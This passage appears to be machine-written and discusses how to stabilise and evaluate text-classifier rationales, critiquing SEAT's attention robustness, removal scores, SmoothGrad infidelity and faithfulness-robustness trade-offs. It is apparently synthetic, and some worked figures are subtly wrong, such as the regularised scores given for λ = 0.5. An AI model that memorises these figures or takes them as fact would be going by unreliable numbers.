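The third condition requires the prediction to stay the same when the attention weights are disturbed. It does not compare the attention for a text with the attention for its rewording. Hu and colleagues reason that rewording acts like noise added to the attention, so weights that tolerate any noise must also be robust to rewording.

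The step doesn't follow, because if every word had the same vector when it reached the attention layer, even unstable original weights would nearly meet all three conditions without any training.

Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as $R = \infty$ and $\tau = 0$, meaning that no disturbance of the weights, however large, would change the prediction. Critics such as Jain and Wallace treat this insensitivity as evidence that attention does not explain the prediction. A rationale made of such weights could be perfectly stable but give no information about how the classifier decides.

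The arithmetic of the attention layer shows what training can do to meet the condition. With two classes, the class score depends on the weights through $\sum_i \tilde a_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is a number computed from word $i$'s vector. A disturbance $\delta$ therefore changes the class score by

$$\sum_i \delta_i c_i \;\le\; R\,\lVert c\rVert_2$$

The limit on the right doesn't involve $\tilde a$. The algorithm in Hu and colleagues' paper updates only the attention weights, so if the word vectors stay fixed, no choice of weights can make the class score less sensitive. The probability can become steadier only by becoming more extreme. For example, lowering a class score of 1.4 by 0.5 moves the probability from 0.80 to 0.71, but the same drop from a score of 4 moves it only from 0.98 to 0.97. If training also changes the word vectors, it can make the $c_i$ more alike, which makes the attention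 matter less.

Hu and colleagues' own ablation, in which they switch off parts of the objective, supports this reading. For BERT on SST with embedding noise ten times as large as in the main test, they found:

| Parts of the objective | Attention change | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the top-k term nor the third condition | 0.140 | 2.617 |
| Third condition only | 0.114 | 0.056 |
| Top-k term only | 0.006 | 0.157 |
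| Both | 0.0000002 | 0.028 |

The third condition alone made the predictions more stable but had little effect on the attention. Most of the drop in divergence appeared with the top-k term, which only pushes the new attention to match the old. It isn't clear why matching unstable weights should make the attention more stable.

Another oddity is that, with ten times as much noise, the divergence for BERT with the full objective was no higher than in the main test, although it should clearly have risen. For the BiLSTM, the divergence rose from 0.00000002 to 0.028, more than a millionfold.

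### The reply from removal scores

Hu and colleagues answer the worry about empty rationales by removing words from the text. If their attention had lost touch with the predictions, removing the words it ranks highest should have little effect. These are their results for BERT:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, SEAT | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
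| SST | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.310 | 0.000 |
| Hate speech | 0.0003 | 0.153 | 0.401 | 0.006 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| IMDB | 0.0005 | 0.160 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

This reply is appropriate because a removal test measures how attention weights rank the words, and that ranking can be useful even when the weights don't control the output. If the scores are sound, the modified attention picks out words that its classifier needs.

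The scale of the scores is a problem, though. Comprehensiveness is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, but the same table gives 6.016 for a simple recurrent network on SST and 6.558 on hate speech. The total variation distances, which have the same limit, reach 23.4 for the BiLSTM. Both kinds of figures might be percentages, but then the 0.497 for BERT would mean removing the top words lowered the probability by half a percentage point, and the reply would no longer hold. If the BERT figures are fractions and the others are percentages, the table mixes two scales without labeling them.

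The baseline looks wrong on either reading. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, removing random words from SST-2 reviews gave BERT a comprehensiveness of 0.202, so 0.003 seems too low for words chosen by ordinary attention, even with different settings. The two columns may also come from different trained models, and Crothers and colleagues showed that removal scores are a poor way to compare models. A better test would report how much better each model's attention-chosen words score than random words in the same model.

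### Can smoothing make a rationale more faithful?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that a constant explanation, the same for every input, has the best possible stability. They ask whether one can make an explanation more stable without drifting towards that useless extreme. To find out, they measure how badly the scores $\phi$ predict the effect of a deliberate change $I$ to the input:

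$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x) - \big(s(x) - s(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the predicted drop in the class score and the second is the actual drop. Lower is better.

The function $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how smoothing can help. At (1.01, 1.00), the gradient is (1, 0) and the smoothed gradient is about (0.53, 0.47):

| Change to the input | Actual drop | Gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
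|---|---|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ to zero | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Set $x_2$ to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Set both to zero | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Lower $x_1$ by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |

The infidelity, or squared error averaged over the first three changes, is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.17 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's is lower because it spreads the credit over two inputs that can replace each other. For the tiny change in the last row, however, the plain gradient is exactly right and SmoothGrad is off by almost half.

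Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of the favourable case. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanation in the neighbourhood. $C_1$ is small if the model responds to the change $I$ in much the same way across the neighbourhood while the explanation's predictions vary. $C_2$ is small if the explanation's errors at different points cancel out. The bound is useful only when this factor is below 1. (They state the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, but the factor is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4.) Smoothing can therefore help when the explanation is jumpier than the model. If the model itself changes from point to point, the theorem promises nothing.

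In their image experiments, smoothing mostly improved both measures. On handwritten digits, the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, the max-sensitivity of the gradient multiplied by the input fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but its infidelity only fell from 0.25 to 0.24.

Lowering infidelity by smoothing did not make gradient explanations much more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from the explanations which of the two a network used. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. People were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed one, no better than guessing. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation that minimised infidelity for this choice between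 picture and caption.

Tan and Tian prove that smoothing a non-robust model with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but they argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and test for it across six explanation methods and four network architectures.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under common settings, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to matching the gradient at the input itself, so the plain gradient scores perfectly by definition and smoothing can only lower the score. Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness over large changes to the input, like those in the first three rows of the table, where the plain gradient can be badly wrong. Readers of a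 text rationale usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing or different, which is a large change, so Yeh and colleagues' standard suits them better. However, Yeh and colleagues' evidence comes from images. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that anyone who publishes an attribution should report.

Some trade-offs remain under any definition. In the toy model, removing "film" lowers the score by 3 in "superb film" and by 2 in "splendid film". Suppose we choose scores $w_1$ and $w_2$ for "film" in the two texts by minimising

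$$(w_1-3)^2 + (w_2-2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1-w_2)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the scores are 3 and 2, with $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 2.75 and 2.25, and as $\lambda$ grows both approach 2.5. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the scores more stable but moves both further from the correct values. Tadesse and colleagues optimise explanations with weighted sums of this kind so that users can choose the balance explicitly. They cite studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with robust ones.

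### Checks before and after

A method meant to stabilise rationales should pass the same tests before and after the change, on texts not used to train or tune it.

The first check on a retrained classifier is its accuracy over several training seeds. The second is how often its labels differ from the old classifier's, because two classifiers that are each right on 91% of texts can disagree on as many as 18% of them. Rationales from the new classifier explain only its own predictions, so they don't apply if the old classifier stays in use.

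The next step is to compute removal scores for the rationales, always alongside scores for random words in the same classifier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a reason to do this after retraining. In its experiments on images with a planted shortcut, one kind of training made the classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut but made its explanations less faithful.

The earlier test with the planted cues "zorp" and "blick" can be repeated on two classifiers, one trained in the ordinary way and one with the stabilising method. Because the correct rationale is known, one can check whether the cue ranks first in as many texts with the stabilising method as without it. The share should not be lower. SEAT would be an interesting case because its top-k term copies the original attention, including any failure to rank the cue first.

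A rationale should also depend on the classifier. Yeh and colleagues randomized the last layer of an image classifier and compared the explanations before and after. With absolute scores, the explanations stayed rather similar, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the plain gradient and 0.62 for the smoothed one. With signed scores, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.10.

Finally, rationales must still differ between texts that call for different reasons. For attention, this can be checked by measuring the divergence, position by position, between the weights of unrelated texts of equal length. Suppose the average divergence between a text and its rewording falls from 0.30 to 0.003. If the divergence between unrelated texts stays at 0.50, the method has made rationales more stable while keeping them specific to each text. If it falls to 0.005, the method has made all rationales more alike,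 reducing both divergences by the same factor. For gradients, control pairs such as "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" serve the same purpose.
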